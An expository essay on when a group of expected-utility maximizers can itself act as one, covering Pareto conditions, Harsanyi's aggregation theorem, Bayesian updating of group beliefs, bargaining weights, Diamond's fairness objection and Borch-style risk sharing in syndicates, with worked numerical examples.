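# When a group of expected-utility maximizers is itself an expected-utility maximizer

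## What it takes for a group to count as one expected-utility maximizer

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices fit one probability function and one utility function. The probability function gives the chance of each way the world might turn out, and the utility function gives a number for how much the agent wants each outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

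Economists routinely describe households, firms and governments as single expected-utility maximizers, usually without modelling the people inside them. But a group can fail to maximize expected utility even when each of its members does. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks whether a group whose members have different preferences and beliefs can be an expected-utility maximizer. The question matters to anyone who treats a firm as a single agent, or who has to design a decision rule for a committee and wants the committee to be coherent.

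### Utilities, lotteries and acts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has utility 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

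If the three outcomes keep their order but their utilities become 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now better. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as on their order. It does not depend on where zero lies or how large the unit is. Doubling the original utilities and adding 1, for example, makes the comparison 11 against 9, and taking the umbrella is still better. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in their zero and unit, so the larger of two temperature gaps is the same on both scales.

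John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive utilities from preferences between lotteries, meaning options with known odds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can vary the odds in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller finds it exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

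The method works only if the traveller's preferences meet four conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function with the right properties exists exactly when they do. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). An agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). The fourth condition, the independence axiom, is the most disputed. Its idea is that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect how the agent compares them. It requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery giving B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B.

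Many people break this axiom in a case that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. One of a hundred tickets is drawn at random. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. The second choice is between 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and 2,500 dollars on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u(2,500), and the second requires the reverse.

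Preferences over lotteries don't determine how one person's utilities compare with another's. Two travellers may rank every lottery over the three cities identically, even though Cardiff would delight one of them and be only the least bad option for the other. Anyone who adds up the members' utilities therefore has to get the weights from somewhere else.

Outside casinos, options rarely come with known odds. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers the general case. It uses states of the world, which the agent does not control, outcomes, which the agent cares about, and acts. An act is an option described by the outcome it gives in each possible state. For example, "leave the umbrella" is the act that gives a soaking if it rains and a dry walk with your hands free if it doesn't. Savage listed conditions on preferences between acts, including a counterpart of independence called the sure-thing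 principle, which requires the agent to ignore, when comparing two acts, any states in which they give the same outcome. From these conditions he derived both functions together, with the probability function unique and the utility function unique up to scale and zero point.

Preferences can reveal beliefs. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely. This inference fails if the prize is worth more to that person when the coin lands heads, so Savage had to rule such cases out. They are common, since money, for example, has a different value to a person in states where that person is dead. When an outcome's value depends on the state, the agent has a state-dependent utility, and we can't determine the agent's beliefs from choices alone.

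### Respecting what the members agree on

A group could easily meet all of Savage's conditions by adopting a utility function that no member holds, picking some probabilities, and ranking every act by expected utility. To count as an agent formed out of its members, the group must also respect their preferences in some way. The usual minimum is the Pareto condition, under which the group shares any preference or indifference that all its members share. The members' preferences are ex ante, meaning that each member judges the acts before the uncertainty is resolved, using their own probabilities.

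The condition has several forms, and it matters which one a theorem uses. De Meyer and Mongin (1995) set them out compactly in *A note on affine aggregation*.

| Form | If the members… | then the group… |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | are all indifferent between f and g | is indifferent |
| Pareto weak preference | all find f at least as good as g | finds f at least as good |
| Weak Pareto | all strictly prefer f to g | strictly prefers f |
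| Strict Pareto | all find f at least as good as g, and at least one strictly prefers it | strictly prefers f |
| Strong Pareto | meet the description in either the first or the fourth row | responds as that row requires |

Pareto indifference is a weak condition. Even a group that reverses every preference of its only member satisfies it. Strict Pareto can also fail to constrain a group, though it looks much stronger. Suppose one of two office-mates wants the room warmer, the other wants it colder, and neither cares about anything else. Any change that pleases one annoys the other, so strict Pareto never applies, and the pair could rank offices by carpet colour without violating it. (De Meyer and Mongin give the algebraic version of this case.) Pareto indifference does rule out this ranking, because both office-mates are indifferent between offices that differ only in carpet colour.

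Such oddities disappear if there is at least one pair of options where all the members strictly prefer the same one. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that if such a pair exists and the members and the group all maximize expected utility, strict and strong Pareto are equivalent. Either one then implies weak Pareto, which implies Pareto weak preference, which implies Pareto indifference.

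Mongin's example shows why one might want the condition. An insurer considering a new kind of policy asks a panel of experts to rank the possible versions. The insurer does not know how to extract the experts' probabilities and has only their rankings. Overruling the panel on a point where every expert agrees would seem to discard the only information the insurer has obtained.

### Two meanings of "as if one agent"

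Three friends choose between A, B and C by majority vote. The options involve no uncertainty, so the friends have no differing beliefs about them. Their utilities, on scales already made comparable, are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second friend | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Third friend | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 15 |

Two of the three friends prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group follows the majority, so its ranking is intransitive and no utility function can represent it. The group could instead have ranked the options by total utility, which puts B first, C second and A last. That is an expected-utility ranking, and it respects every preference the friends all share, over lotteries as well as sure outcomes.

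Whether this group is "as if one agent" depends on which of two questions we ask. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981) separate them in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*. The first is whether there is a complete ranking that agrees with every unanimous preference and that a group probability and a group utility can represent. The second is whether a probability and a utility can represent the complete ranking the group actually has. For the three friends, such a ranking exists, but no probability and utility can represent the ranking they actually have.

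If a group's own ranking is an expected-utility ranking and respects unanimity, then at least one expected-utility ranking agrees with the members' unanimous preferences. The converse does not hold. Several such rankings may exist without the group using any of them, because its votes may cycle or because it may have no complete ranking. Unanimity settles only the pairs on which no member dissents, and the group can leave the others unranked even though each member has a view on every pair.

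Amershi and Stoeckenius treat the choice between the two readings as largely a matter of taste, because their economic results are the same either way. The choice matters much more to someone judging a real committee. A positive answer to the first question means that a planner with one probability function and one utility function could decide for the group without overriding any unanimous preference, but it isn't a prediction of what the committee will do.

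Both readings are about rankings and choices, not inner workings. Economists often use expected utility to predict what people choose, without supposing that anyone performs the calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. For groups, the economists' weaker interpretation is safer, because a group can act on a 45% chance of rain when no member believes 45% and no document records it. Even if a group chooses as a single agent would, that isn't evidence that its choices respect its members' preferences. Economists have constructed markets in which total demand looks exactly like the demand of one consumer, but that imaginary consumer prefers one situation to another while every actual consumer prefers the reverse. We therefore need separate tests for whether a group chooses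 like an expected-utility maximizer and whether its choices respect its members' unanimous preferences.

### Coherence now and coherence later

The requirement so far, which Dietrich calls static rationality, is that the group's preferences at a single moment fit one probability function and one utility function. A statically rational group can still lack dynamic rationality, which requires that when the group learns something, its utilities stay the same and its probabilities change by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the group drops the states that the new information excludes and scales up the probabilities of the remaining states in proportion.

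Two walkers share the original umbrella utilities (5, 0 and 10) but disagree about the weather, so they average their probabilities.

| | Snow | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Second walker | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

So far the pair is an expected-utility maximizer, with one probability function and one utility function. Because both walkers have the same utilities, averaging their probabilities respects every preference they share. Then both hear a forecast that rules out snow. By Bayes' rule, the pair's probability of rain should rise to 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which makes taking the umbrella worth 5 and leaving it worth 4, as before. But the walkers also update individually, the first to a 0.2 chance of rain and the second to 0.7. The average of those is 0.45, which makes leaving the umbrella worth 5.5, more than taking it.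 The pair therefore abandons its plan to take the umbrella if there's no snow, although neither walker has made a mistake.

A bookmaker who knows how the pair averages can profit from this. Suppose the pair accepts any bet that looks fair by its current probabilities. Before the forecast, it will pay 6 dollars for a ticket worth 10 dollars if it rains and nothing if the sun shines, with a refund if it snows. If the forecast then excludes snow, the pair will sell the ticket back for 4.50. If the pair has also bet 75 cents at even money that it won't snow, it loses 75 cents overall whatever the forecast. Dietrich concludes that any group that does not update by Bayes' rule cannot stick to its plans, and that outsiders or its own members can exploit it. Dietrich also proves that a group can avoid this problem by multiplying its members' probabilities in a suitable way instead of averaging them.

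### The order of the checks

By Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, a group whose members assign the same probabilities can maximize expected utility and respect unanimity by ranking options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the members' probabilities differ, these two requirements conflict. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) proves that, under technical conditions on how varied the members are, a group that maximizes expected utility can satisfy the weaker Pareto conditions only by dictatorship, that is, by copying one member, and cannot satisfy strong Pareto at all.

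That result treats each outcome as one indivisible thing that happens to everybody, so it does not rule out a group whose members disagree but can divide their payoff, as they can with money. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, confirm that a group with conflicting beliefs can still act as one agent if each member's share rises linearly with the total. It also matters whether members may bet with each other, because bets let people who disagree about the odds make trades that both sides welcome, which changes the options the group is choosing between.

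Finally, a group that keeps learning and has to live with plans it made earlier, such as a household or a firm, needs dynamic as well as static coherence. A jury that reaches one verdict and disbands needs only static coherence.

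## Members with the same beliefs: adding up their utilities

When all the members of a group assign the same probabilities, they can disagree only about what they want, and each act amounts to a lottery whose odds they all accept. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) worked out what utility function such a group must have if it maximizes expected utility and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

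### The theorem and its proof

Take a group of n members. Write Uᵢ(p) for member i's expected utility from lottery p, and W(p) for the group's. The theorem has three premises:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
- The group also has preferences over these lotteries, and they meet the same four conditions.
- Pareto indifference holds, so the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

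It follows that there are weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant adds the same amount to every lottery's value, so only the weights affect the ranking. A short proof, similar to one in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008), represents each lottery as a list of numbers.

1. For each lottery p, list the members' expected utilities: (U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)).
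2. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them. By Pareto indifference the group is too, so W is the same for both. The group's value therefore depends only on the list, and we can write it as a function f of the list.
3. Now mix two lotteries, with a 30% chance of p and a 70% chance of q, say. Each member maximizes expected utility, so each number in the new list is 30% of the number for p plus 70% of the number for q. The group maximizes expected utility as well, so W mixes in the same way. Hence f of a mixture of two lists is the same mixture of the two values of f.
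4. A function that respects mixing in this way is linear, apart from a constant. With one member its graph is a straight line, because the value halfway between two points is always halfway between their values. With two members it is a flat plane, and the height of a plane is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant. The same holds for any number of members.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) proves the result by contradiction. If the group's utility function were not a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, some small change in the probabilities of outcomes would change the group's expected utility but no member's, which Pareto indifference rules out.

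*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the role of probability with an example. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In one coin toss, both get their favourite fruit on heads and coconuts on tails. In another, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, while Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the two tosses, so the group must be indifferent too, even though only in the second does one member do well while the other does badly. This is why the members' utilities enter separately and add up, and why egalitarians tend to dislike the theorem.

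### Signs and uniqueness of the weights

Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign, so even a group that reverses its members' preferences can satisfy it. Pivato states in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* that under the stronger condition of Pareto weak preference, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative, and under strong Pareto, so that all are positive.

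The reason is simple if each member has some private concern, meaning a pair of lotteries p and q such that this member prefers p and everyone else is indifferent. For that pair, all the other terms in the sum cancel:

W(p) − W(q) = aᵢ(Uᵢ(p) − Uᵢ(q)).

The bracket on the right is positive. If the group must find p at least as good as q, then aᵢ can't be negative, and if it must strictly prefer p, then aᵢ is positive. The equation also fixes the size of aᵢ once we choose scales for W and Uᵢ. Economists call the condition that such pairs exist "independent prospects". When it holds, the weights are unique up to a common factor, which reflects the arbitrary unit of W.

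Without independent prospects, many sets of weights can describe the same group. For example, if two members have identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1 give the same totals as weights of 3 and −1. A negative weight is therefore not proof that the group is working against that member.

We can also start from weak Pareto, which concerns only strict preferences. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a blog post about how a future AI might combine people's preferences, gives the argument. It assumes that there are two options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. If we mix a small chance of C into A and an equal chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the group must too, however small the chance. By continuity, the group can't strictly prefer B to A. Mixing C into B and D into A instead shows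 that the group can't strictly prefer A to B, so it is indifferent.

### A holiday for two

Nadia and Tom are choosing between a holiday on the coast, by a lake or in a city, and they agree on all the relevant odds. Their utilities are in the first two columns.

| | Nadia | Tom | Total | Tom × 5 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lake | 6 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 36 |
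| City | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

With equal weights, the lake is best. If Nadia's weight is 2 and Tom's is 1, the totals become 20, 18 and 10, and the coast is best. The lake is best whenever Tom's weight is between 2/3 and 3/2 of Nadia's.

Although the two disagree about every pair of these holidays, the Pareto condition still limits how the couple can rank them, because it also covers lotteries. A coin toss between the coast and the city is worth 5 to each of them, and both prefer the lake, which is worth 6. If the couple ranked the lake last, it would have to prefer the coin toss to the lake, against the preference of both members.

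Multiplying Tom's utilities by five doesn't change his preferences, since the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. But if the couple keeps adding with equal weights, it now picks the city. To keep its original ranking, it has to cut Tom's weight to one fifth of what it was. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning for the couple until both scales are fixed. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, count this dependence of the weights on the chosen utility functions as the first major objection to reading the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism.

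Once the scales are fixed, the couple's preferences determine the weights. Suppose the couple is indifferent between the lake and a lottery with a 70% chance of the coast and a 30% chance of the city. The lake is worth 6 to both Nadia and Tom, while the lottery is worth 7 to Nadia and 3 to Tom. Choosing the lottery over the lake therefore gives Nadia a gain of 1 and Tom a loss of 3. The couple is indifferent only if these are equal after weighting, so Nadia's weight must be three times Tom's.

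### The group's coherence is a premise

None of this shows that Nadia and Tom will behave as one agent. Hänni lists collective rationality as an assumption separate from the rationality of the individuals. West (2020) says in a footnote to *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* that, given this assumption, it is no surprise that the group has a utility function, but it is surprising that this function must add up the members' utilities. One reader of West's post asked why anybody should care whether a group is rational in this sense, a question the theorem does not address.

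Suppose the couple instead ranks lotteries by the lower of the two partners' expected utilities. The coast and the city both score 0, because each gives one partner a utility of 0, while a coin toss between the two places scores 5. This rule respects every indifference and every strict preference the partners share. But it violates the independence axiom, which requires a couple that is indifferent between the coast and the city to be indifferent between either one and the toss. The couple is therefore not an expected-utility maximizer, although both partners are.

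People sometimes confuse Harsanyi's theorem with a result about single choices. In that result, each available lottery is a point on a graph, with Nadia's expected utility on one axis and Tom's on the other. The set of available points is convex because the couple can randomize between any two lotteries to reach every point on the line segment between them. Suppose the couple picks a Pareto optimal point, meaning that no other available point is better for one of them without being worse for the other. Then some straight line touches the set at that point and has the whole set on one side. The line's slope gives two nonnegative weights for which the chosen point has the highest weighted sum of expected utilities.

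This result doesn't need to assume that the group is coherent, because it covers one choice at a time. Every Pareto-optimal choice maximizes some weighted sum, but the weights may differ from one choice to the next. Harsanyi's theorem gives a single set of weights for every choice the group could face, but only because it assumes that the group is coherent.

### Setting the weights

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but does not determine which to use. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's fruit example, the weights come from the moral ranking itself. Ann's weight is the moral value of giving Ann her best fruit and Bob his worst, on a scale from 0, when both get their worst, to 1, when both get their best. Someone who already has a complete moral ranking can measure the weights this way, but a couple still deciding how to rank things needs another way to choose them.

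One candidate is bargaining power. In John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, the parties choose the lottery that maximizes the product of their gains, where a gain is the expected utility above what that person would get if the talks failed. If failure means staying at home, worth 0 to both, Nadia and Tom go to the lake, where the product is 36. If Nadia could instead go to the coast alone, which would be worth 8 to her and leave Tom with 0, the solution becomes a 75% chance of the coast and a 25% chance of the lake. Nadia then expects 9 (a gain of 1) and Tom expects 1.5. Each person's weight at the Nash solution is proportional to one divided by their gain, so Nadia's better fallback raises her weight to one and a half times Tom's.

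Weights of this kind favor people who have good alternatives, which may be acceptable between business partners but seems much less so between a parent and a child. A designer might prefer a rule that depends only on preferences. One such rule, relative utilitarianism, rescales each member's utility so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, and adds the results with equal weights. Multiplying Tom's numbers by five no longer affects the group's ranking, because the rescaling undoes it. Mongin and Pivato mention several derivations of this rule from different sets of axioms.

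However, the rule's choice depends on which outcomes count as possible. On the three original holidays, it gives the lake 1.2 and the others 1.0 each. If someone then suggests camping, which is worth 5 to Nadia and −10 to Tom, Tom's range doubles from 10 to 20, so his preferences among the original three count half as much. The totals become 1.5 for the coast, 1.4 for the lake, 1.0 for the city and 0.5 for camping. Adding camping switches the couple's choice from the lake to the coast, even though camping itself ranks last. A group that wants to keep the same weights from one choice to the next therefore has to fix the full range of outcomes in advance, including bad ones it never expects to face.

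D'Aspremont and Mongin also get equal weights, but from an anonymity condition, which requires that swapping the members' utility numbers not change how good an outcome is. This condition too applies to numbers whose scales somebody has already chosen, and choosing the scales amounts to deciding how Nadia's gains compare with Tom's. Nebel reports that the philosopher John Broome accepts this and treats weighting people's benefits and comparing them as a single judgement, since deciding that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another is a way of comparing the two.

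Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe preferences under risk and need not measure well-being, so their weighted sum may not be the sum utilitarians have in mind. Weymark (1991) reviews the dispute in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Whichever side is right, a group that maximizes the weighted sum is still an expected-utility maximizer.

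### Bargaining afresh each time

The members can use Nash's bargaining solution to set their weights if they bargain once and then keep those weights. If they bargain again for each new choice, the weights change with the options.

Suppose Nadia and Tom will face one of two choices tonight, with equal probability. One is between an opera, worth 10 to Nadia and 0 to Tom, and a football match, worth 0 to Nadia and 10 to Tom. The other is between a sushi restaurant, worth 10 to Nadia and 0 to Tom, and a pizza restaurant, worth 0 to Nadia and 2 to Tom. Staying at home is worth 0 to both.

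If they wait to see which choice arises and then apply Nash's solution, they toss a fair coin in both cases. For the tickets, the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, and it maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities only if the weights are equal. For the restaurant, it gives Nadia 5 and Tom 1, and it maximizes the sum only if Tom's weight is five times Nadia's, so no single pair of weights works for both choices.

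By bargaining afresh each time, Nadia and Tom end up with a plan that both consider worse than another they could have had. Before they know which choice will arise, Nadia expects 5 and Tom expects 3. They could instead agree that if they get the tickets, they will go to the match with a 90% chance and to the opera with a 10% chance, and that if they go to a restaurant, it will be for sushi. Nadia would then expect 5.5 and Tom 4.5.

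Applying Nash's solution once, to whole plans, avoids this. Tom and Nadia agree on the match if they get the tickets and sushi if they eat out, which gives each an expected utility of 5. Any weight for Tom between one and five times Nadia's makes this plan optimal, so the pair can act as a single agent by adopting such a weight. But if they end up at the restaurant, the plan gives Tom nothing, and he would want to renegotiate. A commenter on West's post points out more generally that maximizing a weighted sum can leave a member worse off than having no agreement.

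Commenters on the post about AI and Harsanyi's theorem discuss a starker case, in which one agent wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants the same share turned into staples. If they fought, each would have a 30% chance of winning. A joint successor that leaves neither of them worse off in expectation would have to prefer a fair coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximizer has that preference, because the expected utility of a gamble can't exceed the utility of its best outcome. One proposed remedy was to toss the coin first and then build a maximizer for whichever side wins. That works in practice, but as another commenter objected, the resulting agent doesn't embody the two sides' joint preferences, since all the compromise is in the toss.

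### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond had already used the same structure in 1967 to argue that a fair group should not maximize expected utility. In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal presents the objection with one kidney and two patients. Each patient has utility 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, so the total is 1 whichever patient gets it. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, and the total is still 1. Harsanyi's group is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the kidney to the first patient. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second patient a fair chance.

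Diamond objects to the premise that the group maximizes expected utility. His objection doesn't conflict with the Pareto conditions, since the two patients disagree about whether to toss. A group could, for example, value each lottery by the sum of the members' expected utilities plus their product. The toss would then score 1.25, and either outright gift would score 1. Such a group respects everything its members agree on. Mongin and Pivato describe work in which Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal derived a family of quadratic rules of this kind from a preference for randomizing. A group that follows one of these rules is fair in Diamond's sense but does not maximize expected utility.

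Harsanyi gave two replies, which Mongin and Pivato assess. The first was that someone who decides for a group should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example tests what those standards are. Harsanyi's second reply was that a "great lottery of life" has already decided who is the first patient and who is the second. For someone who doesn't yet know which patient they will be, giving the kidney to the first already offers an even chance, and a further toss adds nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues have countered that a lottery over who one will be differs in kind from a lottery over what happens, and that the same axioms need not apply to both. Harsanyi's second reply also does little for the actual second patient, who knows which patient they are.

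Broome agrees with Diamond that the toss can be better, but tries to keep expected utility. According to his theory of fairness, as summarized in Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, people's claims to a good should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. When the good is indivisible, a chance of getting it can substitute for a share. The second patient has had that chance if they lose a fair toss, but not if the hospital passes them over. These are different outcomes, so they can have different utilities. If being passed over lowers the second patient's utility by 0.2, total utility is 0.8 when the hospital gives the good outright and 1 when it holds the toss, so the group can prefer the toss while maximizing expected utility.

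If we may redescribe an outcome as two different ones whenever a preference looks incoherent, we can make almost any behaviour fit expected utility, and calling a group coherent then means little. Broome's version is less arbitrary because it counts only differences that there is a reason to care about, but someone still has to say which those are. Redescription also creates a technical problem, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory ranks every lottery over the outcomes, including one that makes "losing a fair toss" certain. That lottery can't exist, because a toss that someone is certain to lose isn't fair.

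Broome's approach is probably more practical for someone designing a group. If the members care about how they are treated, their utilities should reflect it, and the group can keep adding those utilities up. If the members don't care but the designer still wants the group to value fair tosses, the group will have to stop maximizing expected utility.

### Members who cannot rank everything

So far every member has been able to compare any two lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, drop that assumption for both the members and the group. They describe each agent by a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent finds p at least as good as q only if p's expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. If the functions disagree, the agent leaves the pair unranked.

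Utilities still largely add up when the group and its members each have a set of utility functions instead of a single one. Under Pareto weak preference and a technical condition, each function in the group's set is a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of one function from each member's set. The condition isn't demanding, since the members can meet it by agreeing strongly enough on a single pair of lotteries. Under Pareto indifference alone, a function in the group's set may add a multiple of one of a member's functions and subtract a multiple of another.

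A group's preferences can be incomplete even when each member's are complete. Suppose Nadia and Tom each have complete preferences but agree only that neither should count for more than twice as much as the other. They can still rule out a cottage worth 5 to each, since the lake is better on any weights. But they can't rank the lake against the coast, because the lake is better with equal weights and the coast is better when Nadia counts double. A group that won't commit to any weights can rank only the pairs on which its members agree.

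A group can also be more decisive than any of its members. If Nadia can't decide how much she likes the lake and Tom is unsure about the city, the couple can pick one utility function from each person's set, fix the weights and rank everything. The couple is then an expected-utility maximizer that respects the preferences Nadia and Tom share, although neither of them is an expected-utility maximizer individually. Danan and colleagues show that when the group's own preferences are incomplete, it can't always choose the weights separately from the utility functions. In one of their examples, the second member's weight is one quarter when the group uses one of that member's utility functions and three quarters when it uses the other.

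## Members who divide a risky payoff

Business partners can divide what they earn, and a good division can make both of them want a gamble that each would refuse alone. In economics, a syndicate is a group that takes risks together and divides the payoff by an agreed rule. In the simplest theory of syndicates, the members agree on the probabilities, dislike risk and care only about their own money.

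### Efficient division

Suppose two partners own a venture that pays well in a boom and badly in a slump. Under their current division of the payoff, the first would give up to $2 in a boom to get one more dollar in a slump. The second would give up a dollar in a slump for at least $1.20 in a boom. Both gain if the first gives the second $1.50 in a boom in exchange for a dollar in a slump. A division is efficient only if no trade like this would benefit both partners.

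The rate at which a member will trade money between two states depends on the probability of each state and on the member's marginal utility there, meaning the extra utility from one more dollar. Because the partners agree on the probabilities, these cancel when we compare their rates. What remains is that the ratio of the partners' marginal utilities must be the same in every state. Equivalently, there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ such that in every state

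a₁u₁′(x₁) = a₂u₂′(x₂) = … = aₙuₙ′(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the wealth that member i ends up with. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, derived this condition for insurance companies that exchange parts of their portfolios. The weights do the same job as Harsanyi's, since an efficient division maximizes the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Raising one member's weight moves money to that member in every state.

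For a given set of weights, only one division of each total satisfies the condition, because marginal utility falls as wealth rises. The members therefore divide $100,000 the same way whether it came from oil or from shares, and each member's wealth rises and falls with the total. Economists call this the mutuality principle. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase 2022) relates it to pandemics, which make most people poorer at once, though not by the same amount.

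### The group's utility for the total

*Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* (Eliashberg and Winkler, 1981) separates a group's internal decision, how to divide a payoff, from its external decision, which gamble to take. If the group fixes the weights on its members' utilities, it can solve the internal problem first. For each total payoff x, let u(x) be the largest weighted sum of utilities that any division of x can produce. If the group always chooses a division that achieves this maximum, the expected value of u equals the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, so the group can rank gambles by expected utility, using u as its utility function.

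This group's willingness to take risks depends on its members' risk tolerance. For someone with wealth w, risk tolerance is −u′(w)/u″(w), and a higher value means they accept risk more readily. *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* (Borch, 1985) gives a short derivation of the group's tolerance t from the members' tolerances tᵢ.

1. In an efficient division, an extra dollar adds the same weighted utility whoever gets it, so u′(x) = aᵢuᵢ′(xᵢ) for every member.
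2. Let fᵢ be the part of an extra dollar that goes to member i. Differentiating the first equation gives u″(x) = aᵢuᵢ″(xᵢ)fᵢ.
3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives t(x) = tᵢ(xᵢ)/fᵢ, so fᵢ = tᵢ(xᵢ)/t(x).
4. The parts of a dollar add up to one, so t(x) = t₁(x₁) + … + tₙ(xₙ).

The group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances, and each member takes a share of every extra gain or loss in proportion to their tolerance. If one member is risk-neutral, that member's tolerance is infinite and they should carry all the risk.

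### A gamble that each partner would refuse

The arithmetic is easiest with exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−w/T), because risk tolerance is T at every level of wealth. A person with this utility is indifferent between doing nothing and taking a bet with an even chance of winning T or losing about 0.49T.

Suppose one partner has a tolerance of 20,000 dollars and the other 30,000. They can take a gamble with an even chance of winning 50,000 dollars or losing 20,000. Its certainty equivalent is the sure gain or loss that someone finds exactly as good. For the first partner alone, this is

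−20,000 × ln(½e^(−2.5) + ½e^1) ≈ −6,700 dollars.

The same formula covers the other cases.

| | Tolerance | If they win | If they lose | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partner alone | 20,000 | +50,000 | −20,000 | about −6,700 |
| Second partner alone | 30,000 | +50,000 | −20,000 | about −2,000 |
| The pair | 50,000 | +50,000 | −20,000 | about +3,600 |
| First partner with a 40% share | 20,000 | +20,000 | −8,000 | about +1,450 |
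| Second partner with a 60% share | 30,000 | +30,000 | −12,000 | about +2,180 |

Each partner would refuse the gamble alone, but both gain if they split it 40 to 60, in proportion to their risk tolerances. An equal split would be worth about 660 dollars to the first partner and 2,660 to the second, or 3,320 in total. Both would do better than that if they split the gamble 40 to 60 and the first partner paid the second a fixed 600 dollars. Ten such pairs acting together would have a risk tolerance of 500,000 dollars and would value the gamble at about 13,800, close to its average payoff of 15,000.

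Changing the weights would not change the 40 to 60 split. With exponential utility, Borch's condition makes x₁/20,000 − x₂/30,000 the same in every state. The weights determine only that constant, which sets a fixed payment between the partners. The payment raises one partner's certainty equivalent and lowers the other's by the same amount. The pair can therefore decide whether to take the gamble, or which of two gambles is better, before agreeing on the payment.

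### When the division doesn't matter

Robert Wilson asked in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) when a group that shares risks efficiently can choose among them as a single individual would. If the members agree on the probabilities, the group always can once the weights on their utilities are fixed. But the group's utility function may depend on those weights, and then the members can't say which gamble is better until they have agreed on how to divide the payoff. In *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (1989), Pratt and Zeckhauser ask whether three oil companies that may buy a lease together must agree on how to divide costs and revenues before deciding whether to buy.

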